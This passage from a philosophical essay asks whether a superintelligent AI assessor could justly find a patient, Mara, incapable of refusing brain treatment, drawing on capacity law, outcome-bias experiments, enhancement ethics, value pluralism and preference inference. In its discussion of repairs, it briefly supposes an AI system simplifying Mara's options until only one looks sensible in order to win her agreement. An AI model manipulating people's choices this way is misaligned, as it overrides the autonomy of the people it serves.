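Concern about harm can also come back after a court has excluded it. *Between sexual autonomy and protection* (McSherry, 2026) follows the case of ZX, an 18-year-old man with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a history of harmful sexual behaviour. The first judge found that he could not decide about sexual relations because, in the heat of the moment, his impulsiveness would stop him using what he knew about a partner's right to refuse.

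The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that ZX's history was consistent with understanding consent and choosing to ignore it. The judge had not explained how someone who could plan sexual contact with cunning was unable to weigh information about consent, or established that a disorder caused the supposed inability. In 2025 a different judge declared that ZX had capacity to engage in sexual relations, but after another hearing she found that he lacked capacity to decide about contact with other people. The evidence included a night when he was stranded after going to meet someone from the internet, and his request to a younger resident for indecent images.

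McSherry objects that such incidents show risky results but not that ZX was unable to process the relevant information. In her view, the finding about contact let the court control a sexual risk that it could not control directly. She does not say that the judge made a legal error. An expert had also given a functional reason, that ZX's learning difficulty stopped him from solving problems in the moment. Some of the danger was to others, so the case is not purely about paternalism.

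Still, an assessor who fails to show that someone lacks capacity for one decision can try to show it for another. A system that had to accept Mara's refusal might later argue that she lacked the capacity to decide where to live or who should advise her.

### Judging thinking by its results

Experiments by Baron and Hershey suggest why it is so hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. In one scenario, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. Participants rated the decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When a doctor had made the decision, the average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.00 if the operation succeeded and 0.75 if he died.

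In the original study, each participant rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a later repeat with 692 people, each participant saw only one ending, and the gaps between ratings were wider. Doctors' decisions scored 1.81 after a successful operation and 0.45 after a failed one, while patients' decisions scored 1.76 and 0.90. Even the 44 people who said outcomes should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most of the others thought outcomes should count.

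These participants knew how things had turned out, which the person deciding could not. The man who died had taken a reasonable risk and been unlucky. A capacity assessor can only predict the outcome, and Mara has heard the prediction. Considering a harm she knew about when she chose is not the same mistake as blaming someone for bad luck. The experiments also had no group who heard no outcome, and nobody in them was assessing capacity. They make it plausible, but do not prove, that a confident forecast would affect how an assessor saw Mara's thinking. Researchers could test this more directly by showing clinicians the same recorded interview with different forecasts, none of which the patient had heard, and seeing whether their findings changed.

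### What a better forecaster would change

A system that could correctly predict which patients would come to harm at home would prevent many mistakes of the kind staff nearly made with Mrs Friar. It might also detect harms that staff overlook. The Irish therapists said that their colleagues concentrated on physical dangers such as falls and rarely considered how losing a home affects a person's well-being.

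But better forecasts would not correct the bias from assessing only people who disagree. Suppose a ward advises 100 patients to move into care. Forty are unable to make the decision, and half of these object. The other 60 are able to make it, and a third of these object. The ward assesses only the 40 objectors, using a capacity test that is always accurate.

| Patients | Unable to decide | Able to decide | True share unable | Share unable in the ward's records |
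|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Agree | 20 | 40 | 33% | 0% |

The ward misses 20 people who don't understand what they have agreed to. Its records also make disagreement look like a far better sign of incapacity than it is, because everyone recorded as unable to decide had objected. An AI system trained on these records would learn the same error. If the test wrongly failed one capable person in ten, two capable objectors would lose their right to decide, a risk that capable patients who agreed would not face.

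A psychiatric nurse in the English study suggested routinely assessing every patient. This would remove the bias, but it would put many people through a test that the law presumes they would pass. Assessing a random sample of those who agree would be less intrusive. If the ward tested 15 of the 60, it would find about five who were unable to decide. That would be enough to show that its records were misleading, but it would not protect the 15 or so untested patients who were also unable to decide.

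Mara could fairly complain if the system examined her reasoning only because she had refused. Someone who reasoned no better or worse than she does but agreed to the treatment would have received it without having their reasoning examined.

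## How much ability is enough when others have far more

Mara's complaint would disappear if the system examined everyone's reasoning, including that of people who accepted the treatment. But a system that could follow human thinking closely would probably find mistakes in every case. It could then call anyone's reasoning faulty without relying on how harmful their choice is.

A vastly better-informed assessor would find many flaws in how people decide. Trout's *Paternalism and Cognitive Bias* describes biases that persist even when people can have all the evidence they want. Normal people underestimate their own risk of cancer and heart disease, and they save too little for retirement because they care too little about the distant future. Mara, who is deciding about the next few decades, may well care too little about her life at 80.

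Suppose an important decision takes 200 small steps of reasoning, and a typical person has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section.) A human assessor who notices one mistake in ten will find at least one in about 18% of decisions. An assessor that notices every mistake will find at least one in about 87%. If a single mistake were enough to count reasoning as faulty, far more people would lose the right to decide just because the assessor noticed more. But if only one mistake in 100 is serious, even the perfect assessor will find a serious one in only about 2% of decisions.

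So almost everything depends on how serious a mistake has to be. A mistake also doesn't show that someone can't reason properly, any more than a missed turning shows that someone can't drive. Trout thinks that biases routinely stop people from exercising their autonomy, and in a later essay, *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?*, defends institutional intervention to correct them. But institutions can do this without finding anyone incapable, as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension unless they opt out.

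### The inclusivity constraint

Under the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls inclusivity, a workable test must leave most ordinary adults in charge of most of their decisions. This would stop an assessor from disqualifying nearly everyone. The rule comes from the practice of leaving people free to make most of their own choices, including harmful ones. It would be intolerable to hold them to a much higher standard in medicine than in the rest of life.

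An assessor might object that this fixes the answer in advance. Nobody would reject an eye test because most people turned out to be short-sighted, so why reject a capacity test because most people fail it? But an eye test only measures eyesight, while a finding of capacity also determines who has authority over a decision. Society has to choose how much ability to require for that authority, and the right amount can't be found by measuring people's brains.

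Still, a superintelligent assessor would weaken one reason for the rule. When all assessors were human, disqualifying most adults would have meant handing their decisions to other adults with the same faults. If a much better decision-maker is available, the rule has to rest on the value of letting people run their own lives.

### Fixed, comparative and task-relative thresholds

The Encyclopedia gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her ability is the same whether a failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or costs her a place at chef school. We can extend the example to show three ways of deciding whether she is good enough:

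- A fixed threshold might require eight good omelettes out of ten on an ordinary stove.
- A comparative threshold might require her to do about as well as most of her classmates, so she could fail because a group of prodigies had enrolled.
- A task-relative threshold would require her to cope with the kitchen she will actually use, so she could fail if the school replaced its stoves with machines she couldn't operate.

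In modern law, whether someone has capacity depends mainly on the decision they have to make. Doctors once relied on general tests such as the mini-mental state examination, in which patients say where they are and count down from 100 in sevens. Most specialists now consider such tests too general to show whether someone can make a particular decision. But the English Act also requires an impairment of the mind or brain, and it is hard to say what an impairment is without some comparison to how other people's minds ordinarily work.

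More ability might also seem to bring more authority. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, argue that on most theories of autonomy, people who reason better can govern their own lives better. They consider the objection that reasoning ability matters only up to a threshold, which few people fall below. They reply that very few acts of deception or manipulation would then reduce anyone's autonomy, which is hard to believe.

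This is a good reply about autonomy, but it doesn't show that the right to decide also comes in degrees. A lie can undermine the autonomy of a person's decision even when they undoubtedly have the right to make it. People with enhanced minds might be more autonomous than Mara and still have no more say over her treatment than her neighbours do.

### Wikler's argument

The philosopher Daniel Wikler thinks that this right is less secure than it looks. His essay *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) appeared in *Human Enhancement*, a collection introduced by Savulescu and Bostrom. It imagines a future in which some people, but not all, have become radically more intelligent. The argument has roughly these steps:

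1. People differ in intelligence. Equal civil status is a moral claim about competent people, and it doesn't require them to be equally clever.
2. Today's majority restricts some adults with serious cognitive impairments for their own good. It may stop them from voting, making certain financial decisions or going where they like.
3. Enhancement could produce a large population as far above today's normal adult as that adult is above someone whom we now consider incompetent.
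4. If competence is relative, the size of this gap justifies the same restrictions on people without enhancements.
5. If competence is a threshold, it means having enough intelligence to manage in one's society. The enhanced population may build a society that other people aren't intelligent enough to navigate, and those people then fall below the threshold.
6. So on either view, people without enhancements have no secure right to run their own lives.

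Wikler tentatively concludes that in some circumstances the enhanced population might even have a duty to treat the unenhanced paternalistically. He also expects the unenhanced to demand a society simple enough for them. He thinks this could be unfair, because the more intelligent would have to give up the institutions that suit them.

Step 2 is open to challenge. The UN disability committee rejects all such restrictions, and English law allows them only for decisions the person is unable to make. But anyone who accepts some restrictions has to explain why they couldn't spread as Wikler describes.

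Step 5 is more interesting because it doesn't assume that clever people may rule over less clever people. Wikler compares life on a farm with life in New York, where intelligence is a bigger advantage. A person could be competent in one place and not in the other without changing.

### Gentzel's liberal reply

In 2023 the philosopher Gentzel replied with what he calls the Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". Classical liberalism, the tradition of John Stuart Mill, allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good. Wikler infers that it would also allow enhanced people to restrict the liberties of normal people. Gentzel argues that the permission covers only incompetent people, and that normal adults remain competent however intelligent anyone else becomes. He suggests that liberalism could therefore be valuable if enhancement worsens existing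 inequalities, because it would protect the people left behind.

Mill's text gives this some support. As The Victorian Web recounts, Mill denied that a person may be compelled to do something because "in the opinions of others, to do so would be wise", but he did not extend this protection to children. Children lack it because they are immature, and the arrival of cleverer adults would not make today's adults immature.

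This answers step 4, because if competence isn't relative, a gap in ability doesn't by itself justify paternalism. But the answer to step 5 depends on what competence is. The political philosopher Estlund points out that people's competence limits their right against paternalism, even if that right rests on their sovereignty over their own lives. A liberal therefore can't protect unenhanced people just by insisting on their sovereignty. Those people must also continue to meet some standard of competence.

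### When the world becomes too complicated

Suppose that enhanced lawyers write all contracts, and that nobody without an enhanced mind can understand what they are signing, even after a patient explanation. Gentzel could say that normal adults are still competent to sign because competence means the ordinary abilities of a mature human being. They would then keep the right to sign, but they could sign away their homes without knowing it. He could instead say that competence means being able to understand the decision. Normal adults would then not be competent to sign, and liberalism would permit the restrictions he wants to rule out.

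The problem can arise now. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* suggests that advanced societies already seem to require more and more cognitive capacity, while their populations are ageing and ageing usually slows people's thinking.

A liberal's best response is to ask who made the world so complicated, and whether they were entitled to. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) explains why they might have been. We usually think that ordinary adults may set up democratic institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities can't understand. By the same reasoning, "superenhanced" beings might be entitled to replace our institutions with more sophisticated ones, even though we could no longer participate effectively. Douglas adds that we may be harmed simply because it has become permissible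 to exclude us.

But Douglas describes an exclusion from politics. A person who can't follow how a government sets interest rates might still understand an operation on her own knee. Even if enhanced people may run a complicated economy, it doesn't follow that they may make other people's medical decisions.

Gentzel's reply therefore holds for decisions that people without enhancements can still understand, including Mara's. However complicated the rest of her world becomes, she can understand that she will probably lose her memory and independence, and that the treatment would probably prevent this. For decisions that nobody can explain to unenhanced people, the reply needs something more, such as a duty on the enhanced population to keep certain choices simple.

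### What happens to a "most people" benchmark

A comparative threshold would give Mara much less protection. The percentages in the table below are the share of important decisions in which each person makes a serious prudential mistake. The fixed test requires the reasoning skills of an ordinary adult today. The comparative test allows up to twice the typical person's rate of mistakes, and the task-relative test allows a rate of up to 8%.

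| Situation | Mara | Typical person | Fixed | Comparative | Task-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an enhanced mind | 4% | 4% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Most people do, and choices are as before | 4% | 1% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Most people do, and choices are much harder | 12% | 2% | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Mara and her decisions are the same in the first and second rows. She fails the comparative test in the second only because her neighbours have improved. The inclusivity constraint, as usually stated, doesn't help her. If nine adults in ten have enhanced minds, a test that fails everyone else still leaves most adults with capacity.

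Hawkins's two conditions have the same weakness, because she compares each person's ability to look after their own interests with that of most people. Once most people have enhanced minds, being unenhanced becomes a known condition that makes prudential mistakes more likely. Requiring the condition to more than double the rate of mistakes would not protect Mara, because being unenhanced quadruples that rate in the second row.

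Biology would not settle whether an ordinary human brain is impaired, though a court might hesitate to call it that. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that cognitive ability varies continuously across a population, and that "disease" and "abnormality" may not mark natural divisions in that range. The definition of impairment would depend partly on convention, and conventions can follow the majority.

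A comparative test would have strange consequences for people who refuse an enhancement. The first to refuse would be in the majority, so the test would leave them free to do so. Once most others had accepted it, the remaining refusers would have fallen behind, and the assessor could use this as a reason to overrule them. It might even count their refusal as evidence against their ability to decide. *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* imagines a large underclass arising in a decent liberal democracy because biases, distrust and resistance to knowledge lead many people to turn down beneficial technology. That may explain many refusals, but an assessor that applied it to all of them would overlook a person like Mara, who trusts the forecast and refuses for a different reason.

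The majority would not be safe for long either. *Enhancement and obsolescence* (2015) discusses what would happen if brains went out of date within a few years, as phones and cameras do. Under a comparative test, someone with last decade's enhancement could lose the right to refuse a newer one.

### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to tie the benchmark permanently to today's unenhanced adults. Anyone who reasons about as well as an ordinary adult does today would pass, whatever others could do, including an enhanced person whom an injury had reduced to that level. Ordinary adults today can form lasting aims, understand how a choice will affect those aims, and act accordingly. These abilities don't become less valuable because others have more of them, so favouring the human mind of one period is less arbitrary than it may look.

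A fixed benchmark alone would not help people who couldn't understand their contracts, so they would also need simpler choices. The English Act already requires all practicable help, and many adults with intellectual disabilities manage well in complicated cities because they have support. An enhanced society could offer standard contracts with a few clear terms, or pay for advisers whom people choose themselves. This would cost something, as Wikler warned, but it need not hold everyone else back, since enhanced people could go on using complicated contracts among themselves. Douglas also notes that enhancement could benefit people who don't have it, through lower prices and faster scientific progress, so simplifying certain choices seems better than forbidding enhancement to keep the world simple. The greater danger is that whoever simplifies a choice decides what to leave out. A system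 trying to get Mara to accept could simplify her options until only one looked sensible.

The law could restrict only the decisions that nobody can make simple enough for a person. Someone might then need a guardian for an investment but not for an operation. An older article, *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses a term now widely considered offensive, defended laws of this kind. It argued that limited guardianship could give people more freedom than an all-or-nothing finding of incompetence without sacrificing the protection they needed.

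A more troubling proposal is to treat enhancement as the help that the law requires. The system might say that if Mara's reasoning falls short, the obvious practicable step is to improve her brain and then ask her again. Schaefer and colleagues argue that people who care about autonomy should welcome enhancements that improve reasoning. They may be right, but it doesn't follow that anyone may impose one. Changing Mara's brain to find out whether she may refuse the change would take away the choice that the help was supposed to support.

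### The gap between chooser and assessor

This suggests distinguishing how well Mara reasons from how much better the assessor reasons. If her capacity depended on the difference between them, she could have the capacity to refuse treatment when her family doctor assessed her in the morning, but lack it when the AI system assessed her that afternoon. A severely confused patient could also gain capacity if the assessor were equally confused.

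The gap still matters in other ways. A better assessor can explain things more clearly, notice faults that others miss, and make better decisions for people who really do lack capacity. Such an assessor can also unintentionally make the test harder. A superintelligent system can foresee thousands of consequences that no doctor could, and if Mara had to understand them all, she would fail because of how much the system knew.

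The Law Commission's version of the functional test avoids this because it requires only a general understanding. Mara has to know that she will probably need help with ordinary life for many years, but not the order in which the connections in her brain will fail. If she couldn't grasp even the general picture after a clear explanation, she would lack the ability to make this decision no matter who assessed her.

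## Whether the assessor can know that a choice is harmful when values differ

Since Mara grasps the general picture, the assessor can't say that the decision is beyond her. It still has its forecast, but the 99.9% applies only to her decline. That doesn't show that refusing would harm her, though we have mostly assumed so until now. To conclude that it would, the assessor must also know what harm is, and how much a clear mind in old age matters to her compared with a life that nobody has engineered.

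### Four theories of harm

Schantz and Fox apply four theories of harm to C, the woman who refused dialysis after an overdose, and get three different answers.

| Theory | A person is harmed when | Does C's refusal harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Feinberg | They end up worse off than they would otherwise have been | Arguably yes |
| Judith Jarvis Thomson | Something prevents them from being in a better state | Yes |
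| Seana Shiffrin | Their condition conflicts with their will | No |
| James Woodward | Someone violates their rights, or an obligation owed to them | Yes, but so would forced dialysis |

Woodward's theory gives the strangest result. C plausibly has a right to live by her own values, and her doctors plausibly owe her the best care they can give. Forced dialysis would then violate her right, but the doctors would fail to meet their obligation if they let her die. An assessor who treated harm as evidence of incompetence would have evidence that C was incompetent whatever she chose. Shiffrin's theory doesn't help the assessor either, since it makes harm depend on C's own will.

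An assessor might therefore prefer Feinberg's or Thomson's theory, but both have trouble with simpler cases. Suppose a careless doctor injures a patient who would otherwise have gone to an even more careless one. The patient is no worse off than he would have been, so under Feinberg's theory he has not been harmed. Now suppose another patient picks a slightly less effective drug because its side effects are much milder. She doesn't seem to be harmed, but under Thomson's theory she is. That patient has given up some health for something she cares about more, which is what Mara says she is doing.

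Schantz and Fox conclude that philosophers must understand harm before anyone counts it against a person's competence. This requirement is too strict, since people could tell that broken legs were bad long before anyone had a theory of harm. But theories of harm conflict when a person wants or accepts what others would dread, which is when an assessor would most like to rely on a theory.

Shiffrin's theory protects Mara less than it protects C, because C wanted to die, whereas Mara doesn't want to lose her memory. She accepts the loss only as a consequence of refusing treatment, so the decline may still conflict with her will and count as a harm. Forced treatment would also conflict with her will, and the theory doesn't establish which is worse. If harm instead means a prudential mistake, the assessor has to compare two whole lives and show that one is better for Mara.

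### Lives that no scale can rank

According to value pluralism, there are several basic values that people cannot always rank on one scale. Mara, for example, cares about a clear mind, her independence, and living out the life she already has. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Incommensurability alone wouldn't stop an assessor from knowing that a choice is harmful. Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, points out that no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement obviously adds more to a person's life.

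The assessor has a bigger problem if neither life is better and they are not equally good either. Philosophers have used the small-improvement argument to show that this can happen. Let A be Mara's life with the treatment and B her life without it. Let A+ be the same as A, except that she spends a week less in hospital. Suppose that someone who knows all the facts, and judges by Mara's values, reasons as follows:

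1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. By steps 2 and 3, A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

Step 3 is plausible because a week less in hospital seems too small a difference to settle whether someone should let others alter her brain. That difference would settle the question if the two lives were otherwise exactly equal.

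Joseph Raz would say that A and B are incomparable, meaning that A is neither better than B, worse than B, nor equal to it. (Some writers call this incommensurability too.) Chang thinks that they are comparable but related in a fourth way, which she calls parity. Two options, such as a career in law and a career in philosophy, are on a par when they are similar in overall value but very different in kind, and the difference between them is real but favours neither.

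Chang denies that such choices are hard only because people lack information. Someone might have to choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. Nobody is better placed than she is to judge which would hurt her more, and she could reasonably conclude that neither is less painful than the other and that they aren't equally painful.

Mara's assessor therefore has to estimate two probabilities. Suppose the system is 99.9% sure of the decline and, given the decline, 60% sure that refusing makes life go worse for someone with her values. It should then be only about 60% sure (0.999 × 0.6) that she is making a prudential mistake. Knowing more about neurons could raise the first probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point, while knowing more about Mara might raise the second. But if her two possible lives are on a par, knowing more about her should lower the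 second probability until the system is almost certain that refusing is *not* a prudential mistake.

Raz and Chang disagree about how a person can choose rationally in such a case. Raz thinks that someone who cannot compare a pear with a banana may rationally take the pear because she wants it. Chang replies that if the comparison already included her wanting it, Raz is counting it twice, and if it did not, he has switched to a different choice. Chang thinks a person facing options on a par can commit herself to one of them, as people commit to a spouse or a cause, and that the commitment creates a new reason. Mara's wish to stay as she is might be a commitment of this kind. If it is, an assessor who compared the two lives without counting it would miss one of her reasons.

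Not everyone accepts parity. Chang has also defended it with a chaining argument, which starts from a clearly worse option and improves it in tiny steps. In Mara's case, the chain could start from an untreated life plainly worse than the treated one and improve it until it matches B. If no tiny step can turn comparable lives into incomparable ones, A and B must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If "comparable" is vague, the argument probably fails in the same way, and if it is precise, the argument is circular.

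Mara's case doesn't depend on Chang being right. If the lives are on a par, incomparable, or so close that it is vague which is better, the assessor cannot truthfully say that refusing is definitely worse.

She does need step 1, which a defender of the argument for collapse will deny. Chang accepts that a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a large slice of pie, however different their flavours, so pluralism doesn't put every pair of options on a par. Decades of confusion and dependence might be so bad that, even by Mara's own values, an unengineered life cannot make up for them. The small-improvement argument shows that there may be no mistake to find, but it can't show that Mara has made none.

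### Choices for other people, or for God

Even if refusing is worse for Mara, it may not be a mistake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that theories of well-being have usually treated only some of a person's desires as relevant to their own good, which allows for informed self-sacrifice. If Mara gave up her place on the treatment list so that her sister could have it, the system could correctly predict that she would suffer but still be mistaken in thinking that she had reasoned badly. Hawkins's account of capacity also allows for this.

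Religious refusals are harder to classify. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe describes a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against her will because most of society thinks her religious beliefs are mistaken. The doctor may be right about her chance of survival. But he judges her refusal by values she doesn't hold, and he would still be doing so if his forecast were more accurate.

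An assessor could object that her refusal also rests on a false factual belief about what God commands. It would then need to be almost certain about theology as well as medicine, and a record of accurate medical forecasts is not evidence that it is right about theology.

### Choices that change the values by which people judge them

Some choices change the person who makes them. In *Whose Preferences?*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which she could not have known beforehand, and also changes who she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which may show a person what love is like and alter their goals.

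Both of Mara's options could change what she values. The treatment would alter her brain, and the decline would gradually change what she is able to care about. Suppose the system correctly predicts that, if treated, she would be glad of it. It might also predict that, untreated, she would be fairly content at 80 with music and company, and would no longer miss what she had lost. Mara might approve of either future once she was living it, but at 58 she prefers to refuse treatment. An assessor that counts only the treated Mara's gratitude has chosen whose values to use, and the forecast does not determine that choice.

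Later approval can also be worthless as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, observes in an online discussion that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, and that this gives him no reason to take it now. Gratitude for a treatment that works on the brain calls for the same caution, since the treatment might produce the gratitude directly. So does the untreated Mara's contentment, which may be partly due to her no longer remembering what she used to value.

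A test of capacity can't require people to know beforehand what a transformed life feels like, because everyone would fail. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023) argues that the usual rules of consent handle such choices badly because of what they assume about autonomy, rationality and information. That seems right, but a patient who agrees to treatment faces the same problem as one who refuses, so the problem gives no special reason to doubt refusals.

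The assessor can still have evidence that a choice is harmful even if it would transform Mara's values. If the decline brought years of terror, the Mara of 58, the treated Mara and the declining Mara would probably all agree that this was bad. A forecast of such terror would be a much stronger reason against refusing treatment than a forecast of later regret.

### Judging Mara by her own values

The assessor's best answer is that it can use Mara's own values instead of imposing others. Ben-Moshe calls interference "internal" if it corrects a person's judgement by the standard of her own true or ideal self, and "external" if the standard comes from elsewhere. The true self consists of the values she holds most deeply, and the ideal self is the same person with a fuller imagination or more consistent values. The evidence for the true self is mostly in her past, while the evidence for the ideal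 self is mostly in her future.

His example is Mr R., who is paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident and a few days later asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined just such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, because she and their children mattered most to him. A junior doctor who wants to refuse his request can say that she is defending his own values against the effects of shock.

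The earlier statement is evidence, but it doesn't settle what Mr R. values now. He made it while healthy, about a life he had never lived, so Paul's point about transformation applies. If Mara had spent thirty years praising medical progress and then refused the treatment in one bad week, an assessor would have a similar reason to wait. But she has given the same answer in every conversation.

A more ambitious assessor would ask what the person choosing would want if she knew everything relevant. On a full-information account of well-being, that is what is good for her. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, explains how philosophers arrived at the usual version of this account. A thirsty man reaches for bleach because he thinks it is water. His actual desire is a poor guide to his good, so it seems better to ask what he would desire if he were fully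 informed. But a fully informed person would never want to look up the time of a film, because he would already know it, although looking it up may be good for the rest of us. So the theory asks what the fully informed version of someone would advise the actual person to do.

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that a person's good depends on her desires should improve those desires before relying on them. He compares this to changing the battery in a watch, which people do because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right. Sobel replies that information gives the person an accurate picture of what she desires. Someone's favourite ice cream depends only on what she likes, but letting her rinse her mouth between flavours still helps to find out which one it is.

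This gives the assessor a defensible reason to consider what Mara would choose if she were informed, and a superintelligent system might predict that well. It could then say that an informed Mara would choose the treatment, and that the actual Mara is failing by her own standards.

### Objections to the fully informed adviser

Sobel has no quarrel with informing desires, but he had already argued against full information as the standard. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. Muehlhauser and his co-author divide his case into four objections:

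- A person's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed versions, and they may give conflicting advice.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can spoil a person's judgement of the next. The adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and finally remember them all at once. By then, her outlook might be too different from the one she had during each life to judge any of them fairly.
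- The process might drive her mad.
- After experiencing near-perfect lives, she might look on an ordinary human life as we would look on our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

The last of these should worry anyone who wants a superior mind to judge human lives. Yudkowsky replies that it depends on a known quirk, people's tendency to feel losses from their current position more keenly than equal gains. A well-built model would drop the quirk and assess how the actual person would experience each life. That might work, but the model's builder would then have decided which of Mara's reactions are quirks and which are values.

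Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that a person may not care what her informed self cares about. Suppose a tactless woman is advised by her informed self. The adviser would need empathy that the woman lacks to understand how much it hurts her friends when she lists their faults. The woman might then care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about a chocolate lover's order. The second is that such an adviser may be impossible. She would have to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of thick-skinned indifference from the inside, which would make her so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer either.

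Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the adviser is difficult to imagine, not impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if "full information" means knowing everything there is to know about the options. They might not apply to an adviser who knew everything Mara herself could know. But this less informed adviser would also be much more like the actual Mara, who has heard the forecast and still refuses.

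A defender could instead accept an imperfect adviser. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, argues that Sobel's case needs the premise that the adviser never makes a mistake, and that most of the objections fail without it. Muehlhauser and his co-author make a related point about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. They argue that such a system needs only a good estimate of what is valuable to someone, not a definition of it. It could model many informed versions of a person and let them vote and bargain, like a parliament.

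These replies are good if the aim is to advise Mara, but less so if the aim is to overrule her on the grounds of near-certainty. Suppose the assessor models 1,000 informed Maras, and 700 recommend the treatment. It could be 99.9% sure of that result and still be far less confident that refusing is a mistake, since 300 better-informed versions of her would also refuse. If 999 recommended the treatment, the assessor would have a much stronger case, provided it had built the models without assuming the answer.

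The assessor would also have to explain that answer to Mara. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the information an informed self could reliably convey to a person limits what it could reasonably want her to want. Ben-Moshe similarly distinguishes people who could come to accept the better judgement by thinking it over from those who could accept it only after some non-rational conversion. If Mara would see the point of the treatment only after having it, the standard is no longer hers in the sense that made internal paternalism attractive.

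### Telling unusual values from poor reasoning

To model an informed Mara, the assessor first has to find out what she values. It could watch everything she does, but her behaviour reflects both her values and her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

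They describe a person with two functions. A reward function R records how much she values each action in each situation. A planner p turns those values into a policy π, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation, so that

p(R) = π

An observer who knows Mara's policy π perfectly still has to work out her planner p and her values R. Any set of values is compatible with everything Mara will ever do, because there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. The five explanations below all predict the same behaviour.

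| What Mara values | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Doing exactly what she does | Always picks what she values most |
| Not doing what she does | Always picks what she values least |
| Nothing | Acts the same way whatever her values are |
| Staying as she is, among other things | Fairly well, with some ordinary biases |
| The opposite of all those things | Pursues the opposite of her aims, with the same biases |

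Most people would choose the fourth and call the others absurd. Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values. Any program that describes a matching pair must also contain enough information to produce π. The first three explanations need hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest. The fifth is about as simple as the fourth, since it only puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the values, and the two signs cancel.

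The sensible explanation probably takes a longer program, because it has to record exactly how people make mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of human error would have to include the size of this effect and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation takes a longer program but don't prove it, and their whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

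The result applies however intelligent the observer is, because it holds even if the observer knows people's behaviour perfectly. To infer values from that behaviour, the observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasoning well. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree about who is being irrational. But they also disagree, both between and within cultures, and a person's view of her own values can change with the order of the questions.

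Earlier work had tried adding assumptions. Some researchers assumed that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often and their errors are random. This assumption fails when errors are systematic. If Mara refused in ten conversations because of a fixed bias, an assessor who assumed random errors would conclude that she had a very strong preference. Other researchers estimated a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. A method under review for 2019 started from noisy rationality and learned how a person departs from it, partly from examples that show how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann considered it promising. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because it also adds assumptions.

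An assessor could use a version of this method on Mara by studying decisions in which nobody disputes her aims, such as catching a train or keeping to a budget, learning how she tends to go wrong, and then looking for the same errors in her refusal. This would be far better than guessing from the outcome, but it would still assume that she makes the same kinds of errors in decisions about her brain as in these everyday ones.

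Looking inside her brain would add evidence that the theorem leaves out, because two people can behave identically for different internal reasons. That evidence might rule out several rows of the table. But somebody would still have to decide which processes count as caring about something and which count as distorting her judgement. If the assessor treats any process that leads to avoidable decline as a distortion, it has built the outcome test into its model of her mind, and "her own values" will always agree with the forecast.

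### Mistakes that different values cannot excuse

Even when values differ, an assessor can recognise some choices as mistakes. A man who drinks bleach believing it to be water has plainly made an error about means, which anyone can see without a theory of value. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, thinks that we should respect people's choices as well as their preferences, and give extra weight to preferences that are informed and consistent. Even so, he doubts that anyone has a right to walk unawares into an empty lift shaft. In cases like these, an assessor can be as certain of the mistake as it is of the facts, though the usual remedy is still to tell the person.

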